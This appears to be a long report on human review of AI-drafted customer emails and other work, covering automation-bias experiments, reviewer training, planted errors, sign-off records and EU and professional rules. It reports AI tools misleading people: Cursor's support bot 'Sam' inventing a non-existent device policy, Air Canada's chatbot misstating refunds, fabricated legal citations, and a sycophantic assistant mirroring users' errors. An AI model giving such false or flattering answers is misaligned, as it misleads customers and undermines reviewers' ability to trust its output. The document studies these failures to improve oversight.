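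Moffatt applied for the refund within a week and later sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The complaint had reached someone who could report the fault, but the airline still didn't pay the refund. A year later, the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Someone with authority to approve a refund of that size could have ended the dispute in February 2023.

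Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that in April 2025 Cursor, an AI coding tool made by the start-up Anysphere, was logging users out when they switched devices. Users who contacted support received an email from "Sam," an AI system, that called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new policy, which didn't exist. According to eWeek, one such email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature."

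The false answer also hid a possible software fault, because customers who believed it had no reason to report one. Two simple triggers might have helped: a fixed rule to hold any reply that cited a policy missing from the company's list, and a count of questions by subject, which could have shown a sudden rise in those about logouts. The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy, apologised, and said the company was investigating a bug. His correction was clear, but a Reddit post may not reach every customer who received the email.

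### Correcting work after release

When a company discovers that an error has reached customers, it should first stop the tool from repeating it, then contact the customers who can still avoid harm. If the supplier in the exit-fee example had wrongly told a customer on Monday that leaving was free, a call on Tuesday might have reached her before she switched. A week later, she would already have switched, and the supplier could only have discussed with her who should pay the £150.

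The correction should say what was wrong, give the right answer and explain what the company will do for a customer who acted on the mistake. Moffatt had already bought the tickets, so explaining the fare rules accurately was no longer enough. A vague notice that the company has "updated" its information can leave customers unaware that the change affects them.

The company should also withdraw faulty web pages and reports, because people may keep using them. It should replace the page or recall the report, tell known recipients which passages were wrong, and keep the original so that staff can later find out who relied on it.

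Finding other affected work is easier if the company has kept each draft with its date, the model version and the guidance it was based on. A language model can word the same mistake in many ways, so searching for the faulty sentence isn't enough. The furniture shop should also search by cause, looking for refusals it sent after the help article changed where the customer had reported a fault between 30 and 90 days after delivery.

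Two separate searches also give a rough idea of how many cases remain. Suppose the search for wording finds nine affected letters and the search of customer records finds eight, with six in both, so the shop has found 11 in total. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is 9 × 8 / 6, or 12, so about one letter is still missing. If both searches tend to miss the same letters, the true number is higher. For instance, both would miss a letter with unusual wording if an employee had recorded the customer's broken sofa as a change of mind.

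## Training reviewers on the tool they check

General AI literacy covers how AI systems work and how they fail. It teaches reviewers that a language model predicts likely words, that it sometimes invents sources, and that a confident tone is no evidence of accuracy. Tool-specific training covers how one tool performs at one company's work. It would teach the email company's reviewers that their tool tends to grant the exit-fee waiver too early and has no access to phone recordings. They would also learn that "Source found" means only that the software found a matching page, and that they can settle most doubts about the waiver by checking the contract's end date.

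Some laws require employers to train staff who use AI. A general course is the easiest training to buy, but it leaves reviewers to find out for themselves where their own tool makes mistakes.

### What general training achieves

In a randomised trial in Pakistan, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 44 physicians who had completed a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. The researchers gave half of the physicians recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

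| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If scores on those cases were unaffected, the reasoning score on the other three fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been even larger.

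The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done much worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice on three cases rather than from the harm done by bad advice.

In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a score and traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Information about the particular tool and case helped people who already had general training, although the trial changed what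 they saw on screen rather than their training.

Studies of AI literacy courses often don't measure error detection. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some of the 274 participants acted as a language model in training, while the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Those who played the model rated their own AI literacy higher (55.2 against 51.4 out of 70), and their odds of giving in to a persuasive chatbot were 42% lower. The chatbot asked for money or recommended a hotel, so the result doesn't show that they would notice an error such as a wrong fee.

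*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) came closer to testing judgement. After a short workshop, middle-school students were less likely to accept vague prompts for a science task and asked more follow-up questions. But the workshop may have mainly made them stricter, because their overall ability to tell vague prompts from well-specified ones was only slightly higher than that of students without the workshop, and that difference may be due to chance.

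People who have taken a general course on AI may still not be able to tell when it has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's limitations and then a case to diagnose before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated its influence higher than did students whose accuracy didn't change, so they apparently noticed that it had changed their minds but not whether the change was for the better. Because all the students heard the lecture, the study can't show what the lecture added.

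### Practising on failures

The idea of training people on a machine's failures comes from research on industrial control. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, half the students also experienced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm.

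In the test that followed, the aid raised no alarm for the tenth fault. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised on missed alarms. At the next missed alarm, three faults later, the rates were 22% and 18%, so the first group had learned nearly as much from one failure during the test as the second had from the training.

The benefit of practising on missed alarms did not extend to wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students followed it, regardless of practice. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who had practised on wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch more closely for faults when there was no alarm. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of every function the operator relies on. This suggests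 that practising on wrong figures may do little to help email reviewers notice omissions.

The exact percentages are unreliable because the analysis included only 23 students, but a larger experiment also found that experiencing a failure helped. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 students use a similar aid. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 20% of those who had never seen it fail followed the advice, compared with 5% of those who had seen one wrong diagnosis at the start. It made no significant difference whether the aid had been right five or 20 times in a row just before the final failure. The session lasted at most about two hours, so the experiment can't show whether seeing one failure still protects a reviewer a month later.

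Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice had opened all the information they needed to reject it, but four of those five could not properly report what they had seen. A trainer who checks only whether reviewers open the contract would pass reviewers who make the same mistake.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two experiments are consistent with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some students still failed after practice. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) makes a more optimistic argument, comparing exposure to AI failures with vaccination and citing research on persuasion in which resistance to one argument carried over to others. The paper doesn't test for this effect in people checking AI output, and the control-room results suggest that a company shouldn't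 count on it.

#### Tests with language models

People learn little from a language model's mistakes unless they find out that it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an AI assistant and then gave a final answer. Some assistants always argued for the right answer, and others always argued for a wrong one.

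| | Persuaded by the accurate assistant | Persuaded by the inaccurate assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Told the right answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

People who were not told the correct answers never learned to distrust the bad assistant. A reviewer who approves faulty drafts and never hears about the errors is in much the same position, though one who has the customer's record open is more likely to notice the errors unaided.

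Feedback also helps people drop bad rules of thumb. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who were told after each attempt whether they had correctly picked the AI-written text were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those without feedback. Several people in the group without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they stuck to a flawed strategy. Spotting AI authorship is a different skill from spotting errors, but a reviewer could similarly stick to a bad rule such as "drafts with links are safe".

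*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing tool-specific teaching. Twenty people decided whether they would trust GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, to answer each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people became better at predicting when the model would fail.

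Teaching also made some judgements worse. On questions about general facts, participants' accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87%, but on moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%. The researchers think people applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. In an email team, a reviewer who has learned that "the tool gets waivers wrong" might start deleting waivers that customers are due.

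The study had no comparison group that went without the teaching, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. It also measured whether people could predict a failure before seeing an answer, which is closer to routing than to review. An earlier experiment with the same teaching material found no improvement in how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help.

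### A syllabus for reviewers of customer emails

The course below is for one new reviewer at the email company. It is based on the experiments, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Session | Hours | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool can see | 0.5 | Follows one email from the customer's message to the draft, and lists the records the tool had and those it lacked |
| The company's rules | 2 | Answers 15 past emails without AI, then compares the replies with an expert's |
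| The tool's usual errors | 1 | Studies 12 faulty drafts, each beside a correct draft that looks similar |
| Ticks, highlights and scores | 0.5 | Explains what each mark on the screen has and hasn't checked |
| Practice with answers | 2 | Reviews 30 drafts, ten of them faulty, and learns the right decision after each |
| A realistic queue | 4 | Reviews 60 drafts, three of them faulty, and escalates doubtful cases |

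The paired drafts in the third session should reduce the problem that Stringham and colleagues found. One draft would wrongly grant the waiver with twelve weeks left on the contract and the other would correctly grant it with five, so the reviewer learns the limit of the rule and doesn't become suspicious of waivers in general. The faulty drafts should include all six kinds of error listed earlier, because practice on one kind may not help with another.

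Reviewers should also practise reading the customer's message before the draft. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) found that people who were less influenced by planted misinformation read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently once they had verified the AI's answer, while those who were more influenced kept returning to the AI's text. Careful people may simply work that way, so teaching the habit might not make others careful, but it adds no work.

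The session on rules should include how to question an AI system without suggesting the answer. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their value for survival, then consulted an AI assistant. People with worse rankings got worse advice, because the assistant tended to mirror their mistakes. Training in how to write prompts reduced the mirroring but did not end it. The billing specialist should therefore ask "What is the exit fee on this contract?" instead of "The exit fee is waived, isn't it?"

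Ten hours of a reviewer's time cost $450 at $45 an hour. One of the company's five reviewers handles about 80 faulty drafts a month, so each extra percentage point of detection saves about $160 a month. The course would recover the cost of the reviewer's time within a month if it raised detection by three points without increasing overcorrection. The trainer's time would add to the cost, but most of the material can be reused until the tool changes.

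### Planted errors as practice and as measurement

Airport baggage screening is the established example of planting errors during real work. Software called Threat Image Projection adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real passengers' bags. After the screener decides, a message reveals that the threat was artificial. This gives screeners practice and feedback on threats they might otherwise never see, and lets managers measure how many they catch.

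A business can do the same with drafts by taking a sound one, changing the exit fee or deleting the answer to one of the customer's questions, and putting it in the review queue. Because the business knows how many errors it planted, it can count how many reviewers missed, which it can't do from the correction log.

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. The estimated detection rate is 30/50, or 60%, but another 50 might have given a different result. With n planted errors, an approximate 95% interval is:

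[d + z²/(2n) ± z × √(d(1 − d)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The interval for the reviewers' catch rate here is roughly 46% to 72%. With 400 faulty drafts a month, that means between about 110 and 215 errors reach the company's customers. If reviewers caught 120 of 200 planted errors, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%.

Fifty errors are enough to show that a team is missing a lot, but too few to rank its members. If one reviewer catches 30 out of 50 and another catches 35, the second may be no better, since two equally good reviewers would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. The company should also check how often reviewers change drafts known to be correct, because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every error.

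Planting errors can also make faulty drafts less rare. With the better model in the earlier example, only 50 of 10,000 drafts are faulty, and reviewers catch 30% of them. Adding 365 planted errors would bring the faulty share back up to 4% and cost about $1,100 in reviewing time. If the detection rate then returned to 60%, reviewers would stop 15 more real errors, worth $3,000. That recovery is an assumption, and the net gain would disappear if reviewers also spoiled about ten more correct drafts. In the laboratory, short periods in which targets were common raised false alarms as well as detection.

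#### Unrealistic errors

The measured detection rate is reliable only if the planted errors have the same mix of types as the real ones. If the company plants only wrong digits, and reviewers catch 82% of them, it will expect 72 of its 400 faulty drafts to get through. But if half of the real errors are wrong digits and half are misapplied rules, of which reviewers catch 31%, 174 will get through.

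Planting errors copied from the correction log produces a similar bias, because the log contains only mistakes that somebody caught. Audits and customer complaints are better sources. The company should also write planted errors in the tool's usual style, because reviewers who see clumsy edits learn to recognise planted errors instead of real ones.

A planted error can also turn out not to be an error. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted 34 wrong scores among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and showed the ratings to 12 experts. They excluded eight from the analysis after screening out cases where the experts' consensus was unclear or where spotting the mistake required knowledge from outside the video. If they had kept all 34, an expert who caught all 26 valid errors and none of the others would have scored 76%. A second person should therefore confirm that each planted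 error is really an error and that a reviewer could find it using the records available.

The experts did fairly well on the valid errors. Their agreement with the AI's scores separated planted errors from sound scores at 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. But each planted score was at least two points off on a five-point scale, and the experts knew the AI could be wrong, so subtler mistakes in a routine queue would probably be harder to catch.

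#### Accidental release

A planted error in an email becomes a real error if the email goes out. If reviewers caught 60% of 50 drafts with planted errors, they would approve the other 20. The safest method is to use copies of old cases with no working customer address, and to have the software intercept any attempt to send them. A reviewer might also change the account record or phone the customer, so practice cases need copies of the records too. The software should reveal the planted error as soon as the reviewer decides.

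If a reviewer escalates a planted draft, the system should credit the reviewer with a catch and close the case before a team leader spends 15 minutes on it.

#### Effects on trust

Planted errors can lower trust in the tool more than its accuracy warrants. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students' trust dropped sharply after the aid failed once early on. It recovered slowly but was still below the other group's after an hour and a half, though the aid had been right 15 times since. These students also checked slightly more of the relevant information, 97% against 92%, so lower trust was useful there, but an email reviewer who responded to lower trust by rewriting sound drafts would do harm.

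*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found that people who had come across invented content in everyday use did not generally lose trust in language models, but adjusted it to the task and its stakes. This is based on people's own accounts, which may differ from their behaviour. To help reviewers adjust their trust, the company can tell them each month how many errors were planted and how many were real.

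Reviewers also need to trust their managers, so the company should tell them that it plants errors in some drafts, without saying which ones, and use the results for coaching. If a missed error can cost someone a bonus, reviewers have a good reason to warn each other about the drafts with planted errors, and the measured detection rate will rise even though their reviewing hasn't improved.

### When the model changes

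Tool-specific training can go out of date the day the model changes, because a new model may have different weaknesses. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school maths problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. On the same problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while the newer GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. If this holds for business drafts, lessons about typical errors will become less useful as models improve, and knowledge of the company's own rules will matter more.

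Training on broad categories of error probably stays useful longer than training on specific examples. Potts and Sudhof found a similar mix of failure types in older and newer chatbots, so a reviewer who has learned to look for omissions may not need to relearn that skill when the model changes. But a warning about early waivers could become harmful if the new model handles waivers correctly, because reviewers would focus on waivers and miss errors elsewhere.

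The company can keep a few hundred past emails and have the old and new models draft replies to them. An expert then marks the errors without knowing which model wrote each draft. The results show which examples to drop from the course and which to add, and a half-hour briefing may be enough to teach reviewers the changes. Changes to the company's help articles, its prompts or the marks on the review screen need the same check. A supplier's unannounced update needs it too, but the company will notice the update only if it records the model version with each draft.

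### Losing the skill to judge a draft

Reviewers need to know the work as well as the tool. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to assess real cases of possible autism, some of them with software that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. None had formal education in AI, but about half had completed their medical training.

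| | Correct when the software was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in medical training | 69% | 0% |
| Medical training completed | 56% | 67% |

Medical knowledge seems to have protected the fully trained clinicians from the software's wrong suggestions, although they were no better than the trainees when the software was right. The evidence is thin because only two cases had a wrong suggestion and no clinician saw both, so the right-hand column is based on about ten decisions. The software also used an older type of language model that labels text rather than writing it.

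Experienced staff who review drafts instead of writing them may gradually become more like those trainees, much as plant operators lost skills through automation. Bainbridge also argued that someone who takes over from a machine in trouble needs a lighter workload than average. But an email team's workload rises when an outage or a serious fault stops AI drafting, because the team then has to write every reply, which takes longer than checking one.

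Reviewing probably preserves more skill than watching a control panel, because reviewers still read contracts and apply rules. Their ability to notice what is missing may be more at risk, since they start from a draft instead of deciding for themselves what a reply should contain. No experiment described here followed reviewers long enough to measure such a loss.

Regular practice is cheap enough to justify without that proof. If each of the five reviewers wrote 20 replies a month from scratch, at four extra minutes each, the added time would cost the company $300. Preventing two errors a month would more than cover that. The practice should include unusual cases, which reviewers are most likely to forget how to handle, and an expert should grade a sample of the replies. If the grades fall over several months, the company has evidence that its reviewers are losing the skill. Recruits who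 have never drafted replies need more practice, and could spend their first weeks writing them before they approve any.

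## Who signs off, and what law and professional rules require

Checking a draft is separate from deciding to release it, and in a busy team it can be unclear who made that decision. Sign-off makes this clear by having a named person accept responsibility for releasing one exact text. That person can refuse to release it and leaves a record of what they checked. In the exit-fee case, the billing specialist did most of the checking, but the team leader signed off.

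"Approved" beside a name is a poor record because it looks the same whether the reviewer read the contract or skimmed the email. A better entry would be: "Fee of £150 checked against contract end date. Call recording heard, fee waived. Prices of other tariffs not checked." People easily forget the last sentence, but it shows a colleague where an error could still be.

An entry like that takes about 30 seconds to write. For the hypothetical company's 10,000 emails, that adds up to 83 hours a month, or about $3,750. Software can automatically save the reviewer's name, the time, the model version and the final text, so the company can ask for written notes only where an error would be expensive or someone has made an exception to a rule.

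Sign-off should lapse when the text changes. If a colleague asks the drafting tool to make an approved email friendlier, the tool may also change a date, and the reviewer would then be on record as approving words they never saw.

Authority to refuse is harder to verify, because a policy can grant it even when deadlines keep reviewers from using it. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that override rights should be "operationally meaningful, not only formally available." A manager can get some idea by asking when someone last refused to release a draft and what happened to that person afterward.

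### Whether accountability makes people check

Research on this question began in simulated cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored instruments during simulated flights. Half also had an automated aid, which failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.2. The aided students also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the instruments, unlike the aid, were always right. Overall, they still handled more events correctly than the students without the aid, 89 of 100 compared with 84.

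In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a similar task to test whether accountability reduces these errors. Participants who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Those who expected to justify their response speed or their performance on a separate tracking task did not show the same improvement. A company that judges its reviewers by drafts per hour is therefore holding them accountable for the wrong thing.

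Later evidence is thin but mostly consistent with this. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable for their performance. Both aids were far less reliable than a drafting tool that is right 96% of the time, so accountability may help less when reviewers rarely encounter errors. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) reports that pressure to perform well improved the decisions people made with AI advice, though such pressure isn't quite the same as having to explain oneself.

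According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. It is still unclear how much accountability for an AI system's errors changes people's reliance on it. An experiment registered as *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* is testing this with forecasts of product demand and runs until December 2027.

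The kind of accountability matters a great deal. In a 1999 review of the psychology research, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed listener whose views they don't know, and who cares about accuracy and how they made the decision. People tend to say what the listener wants to hear if they know what that is, and to defend a decision if they learn only afterwards that they must explain it.

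A company could apply this by having a team leader pick five of each reviewer's approvals at random every week and ask what they checked. For five reviewers, at four minutes per approval, this costs about $760 a month in the team leader's and reviewers' time. It would pay for itself if detection rose by one percentage point, as long as nervous reviewers didn't start rewriting sound drafts. Just telling reviewers they are responsible is cheaper, but there is less reason to expect it to work.

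### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame similarly protects the system and the company behind it.

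Uber's 2018 crash in Arizona partly fits the description. One of the company's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. The driver had been looking at a phone, so the blame had some basis. But investigators also criticised how Uber supervised its drivers, and people are bad at watching a car that mostly drives itself.

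The same problem arises in an office. Each of the email company's five reviewers checks about 2,000 drafts a month, of which 80 are faulty. At a detection rate of 60%, 32 faulty emails go out under each reviewer's name every month. Even an excellent reviewer who caught 90% would miss eight. If the company disciplined people for every missed error, it would discipline all five reviewers every month. In practice, it would probably punish only the reviewer who had approved an email that reached a newspaper.

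It is fairer to hold reviewers responsible for doing the checks, such as opening the contract, and managers responsible for the overall error rate, since managers choose the tool, the workload and what reviewers see on screen. Before blaming a reviewer, a manager should ask whether a careful person with the same few minutes and records would have caught the mistake.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

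The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable and some of the duties from 27 July 2026. Three of the Act's provisions concern human review or the people who do it.

Article 14 covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used to sort job applicants or assess whether a person is creditworthy. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. A related article requires businesses that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

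None of this is binding yet. The amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many systems on the market by those dates will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies and covers ordinary drafting tools. It used to require businesses to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July, businesses have only had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. A company could comply by offering a general course that leaves its reviewers unable to spot a misapplied waiver.

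#### Labelling text on matters of public interest

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required businesses to label AI-written text as AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for it.

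Under the European Commission's guidelines on this article (2026), someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Correcting the grammar is not enough, nor is a quick approval or a check by another AI system. If an AI system makes a substantive change after sign-off, the exemption no longer applies. The business should also publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility. This can be a company or a job title, so the reviewer need not be publicly associated with a mistake. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they indicate what regulators will look for.

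William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* advises that organisations will need documented editorial workflows that name who is responsible. The sign-off record described above would meet this need if it shows what the reviewer checked.

DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a financial firm that would have to disclose its use of AI if it published AI-written market commentary on investment issues of public interest without substantive human review. Article 50(4) therefore doesn't require review, because a business can label the text instead. Readers of labeled text know that AI wrote it, but the figures in it may still be wrong.

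Most of the work that businesses have AI draft for customers falls outside these rules.

| AI-drafted text | Article 14 (oversight) | Article 50(4) (labelling) |
|---|---|---|
| Email to a customer about an exit fee | No | No, because it is private correspondence |
| Consultant's advice to a client on complying with a law | No | No |
| Ordinary product description | No | No, unless it makes claims about matters such as health, safety or sustainability |
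| Investor information on a listed company's website | No | Yes |
| Letter refusing a loan because of an AI credit score | Yes, from December 2027 | No |

The third row could surprise an energy supplier. A web page that lists a tariff's prices is probably outside the rule, but if it also makes claims about how green the tariff is, the supplier can't rely on the Commission's example of exempt text.

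Other laws still cover content that these provisions leave out. For example, Air Canada had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's wrong answer under ordinary rules on negligent statements.

### Meaningful involvement in automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then usually ask for a human to intervene. Refusing someone credit would count as such a decision, but quoting an exit fee normally would not.

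A lender might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" on each refusal. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes European and British regulators who reject such token involvement. The European guidance requires review by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a score without influencing the outcome, the decision still counts as automated.

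In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Having an employee make the final decision may therefore not be enough to avoid the EU's rules on automated decisions. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement.

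A reviewer's results don't always show whether they are rubber-stamping. Suppose a loan officer confirms 500 AI-proposed refusals in a month and changes none. If 2% of the refusals were wrong and the officer caught 60% of those, we would expect about six changes, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.2%. That would be strong evidence that the officer isn't really deciding. But if only 0.2% were wrong, an officer with the same catch rate would change none in about 55% of months. So a lender needs an independent estimate of the error rate, or planted errors, before it can tell whether an officer is reviewing carefully.

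The EU may change Article 22 of the GDPR. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that, as of 1 July 2026, a proposal to amend the regulation still had to go through the legislative process.

### Lawyers, auditors and financial firms

Professional rules often demand more than general law does, because the professional's signature is part of what the client pays for.

Courts have been strictest with lawyers. In June 2025 the High Court in London heard two cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had cited 45 authorities, 18 of them fictitious, which came from the client's research with AI tools. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when someone else did the research. It also said that guidance alone was not enough, and that in future it would ask whether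 managing partners and heads of chambers had taken practical measures.

Two American rulings from 2025 differed on whether to penalise law firms or individual lawyers for AI errors in court filings. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer used AI to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who built a brief on it without knowing its origin. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong. The special master handling the dispute wrote that the brief had at least intrigued him until he looked up the cases. He ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 but did not penalise any individual. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, one lawyer added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and two others put their names to the filings. A federal judge in Alabama removed all three from the case and publicly reprimanded them, but took no action against their firm.

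These lawyers could have looked up each case in minutes, and nothing stopped them, so they were not in a moral crumple zone. The worry would be more serious if a court punished a junior lawyer who had an hour to check 200 citations. A firm that responds to these rulings by checking only that cited cases exist will still miss real cases that don't support the argument.

The international standard on audit documentation has long required auditors to record who did the work, who reviewed it, when they did so and how far the review went. These duties still apply when AI drafts the work. In June 2025, Britain's Financial Reporting Council reported that the six largest audit firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools, including AI, affected the quality of audits.

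Hom, an internal auditor writing in a personal capacity after several well-known accounting firms published material that AI had made up, checks AI work more carefully when more is at stake. A summary of a team discussion gets a quick look. Anything that goes to a stakeholder or into a final audit report gets a careful, hands-on review every time. Hom also asks the AI to list its assumptions and uncertainties, which may suggest where to look but can't replace opening the sources.

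American brokerage firms have one of the most specific rules. Under Rule 2210 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, a qualified principal must generally approve a written communication before it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The firm must record the principal's name and the date. A message to fewer people needs supervision but not advance approval. The rule applies whether a person or an AI system wrote the draft. Companies in other industries could likewise base the level of review on how many customers an error would reach.

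In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA suggests that firms using generative AI log prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when.

### The criticism that oversight rules assume too much

Green examined 41 policies on the use of algorithms by governments. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and some demand meaningful human input. He found that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty algorithms. An agency can buy a bad system, point to the official who reviews its output, and blame that official when the system fails.

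Part of the reason is that overseers are often on a tight schedule and "have many cases to review" (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). Accuracy is another reason. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic system, DocBot, that is right in 90% of cases and is overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. If each diagnosis is a yes or a no, and the doctors' errors are unrelated to DocBot's, the two will disagree in 26% of cases, and DocBot will be right in about 69% of those. A doctor who overruled DocBot at every disagreement would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. Oversight helps only if the doctor can recognise the minority of disagreements in which DocBot is wrong.

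*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, applies Green's criticism to Article 14. The criticism is only partly fair there, because Article 14 mentions automation bias and the Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority. But knowing about a bias does little to prevent it. Most of the students whom Bahner and colleagues only warned about a faulty aid still missed its first failure. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

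Defenders of oversight reply that people can do it under the right conditions. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four: the power to change the outcome, suitable access to the relevant information, control over one's own actions, and fitting intentions. A billing specialist meets them if he can stop the email from going out, has the contract open, isn't too exhausted to act on his judgement, and wants the customer to get the right answer more than he wants to clear his queue. The list is useful for finding out why a review step fails, but it doesn't show how often a step that meets all four conditions will succeed, since the specialist could still misread the waiver.

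*The Human Oversight Fallacy* accepts that human oversight is still necessary, but argues that it risks giving only an illusion of control unless the law specifies the conditions that make it meaningful. The paper proposes building oversight into an organisation's structure instead of relying on a person to approve outputs one at a time.

Green's criticism also applies more strongly to the government decisions he studied than to most business drafts. If a judge follows a wrong risk score, someone may stay in jail, so a reviewer who catches 60% of such errors is not an adequate safeguard. For the email company, catching 60% of faulty emails is still worthwhile.

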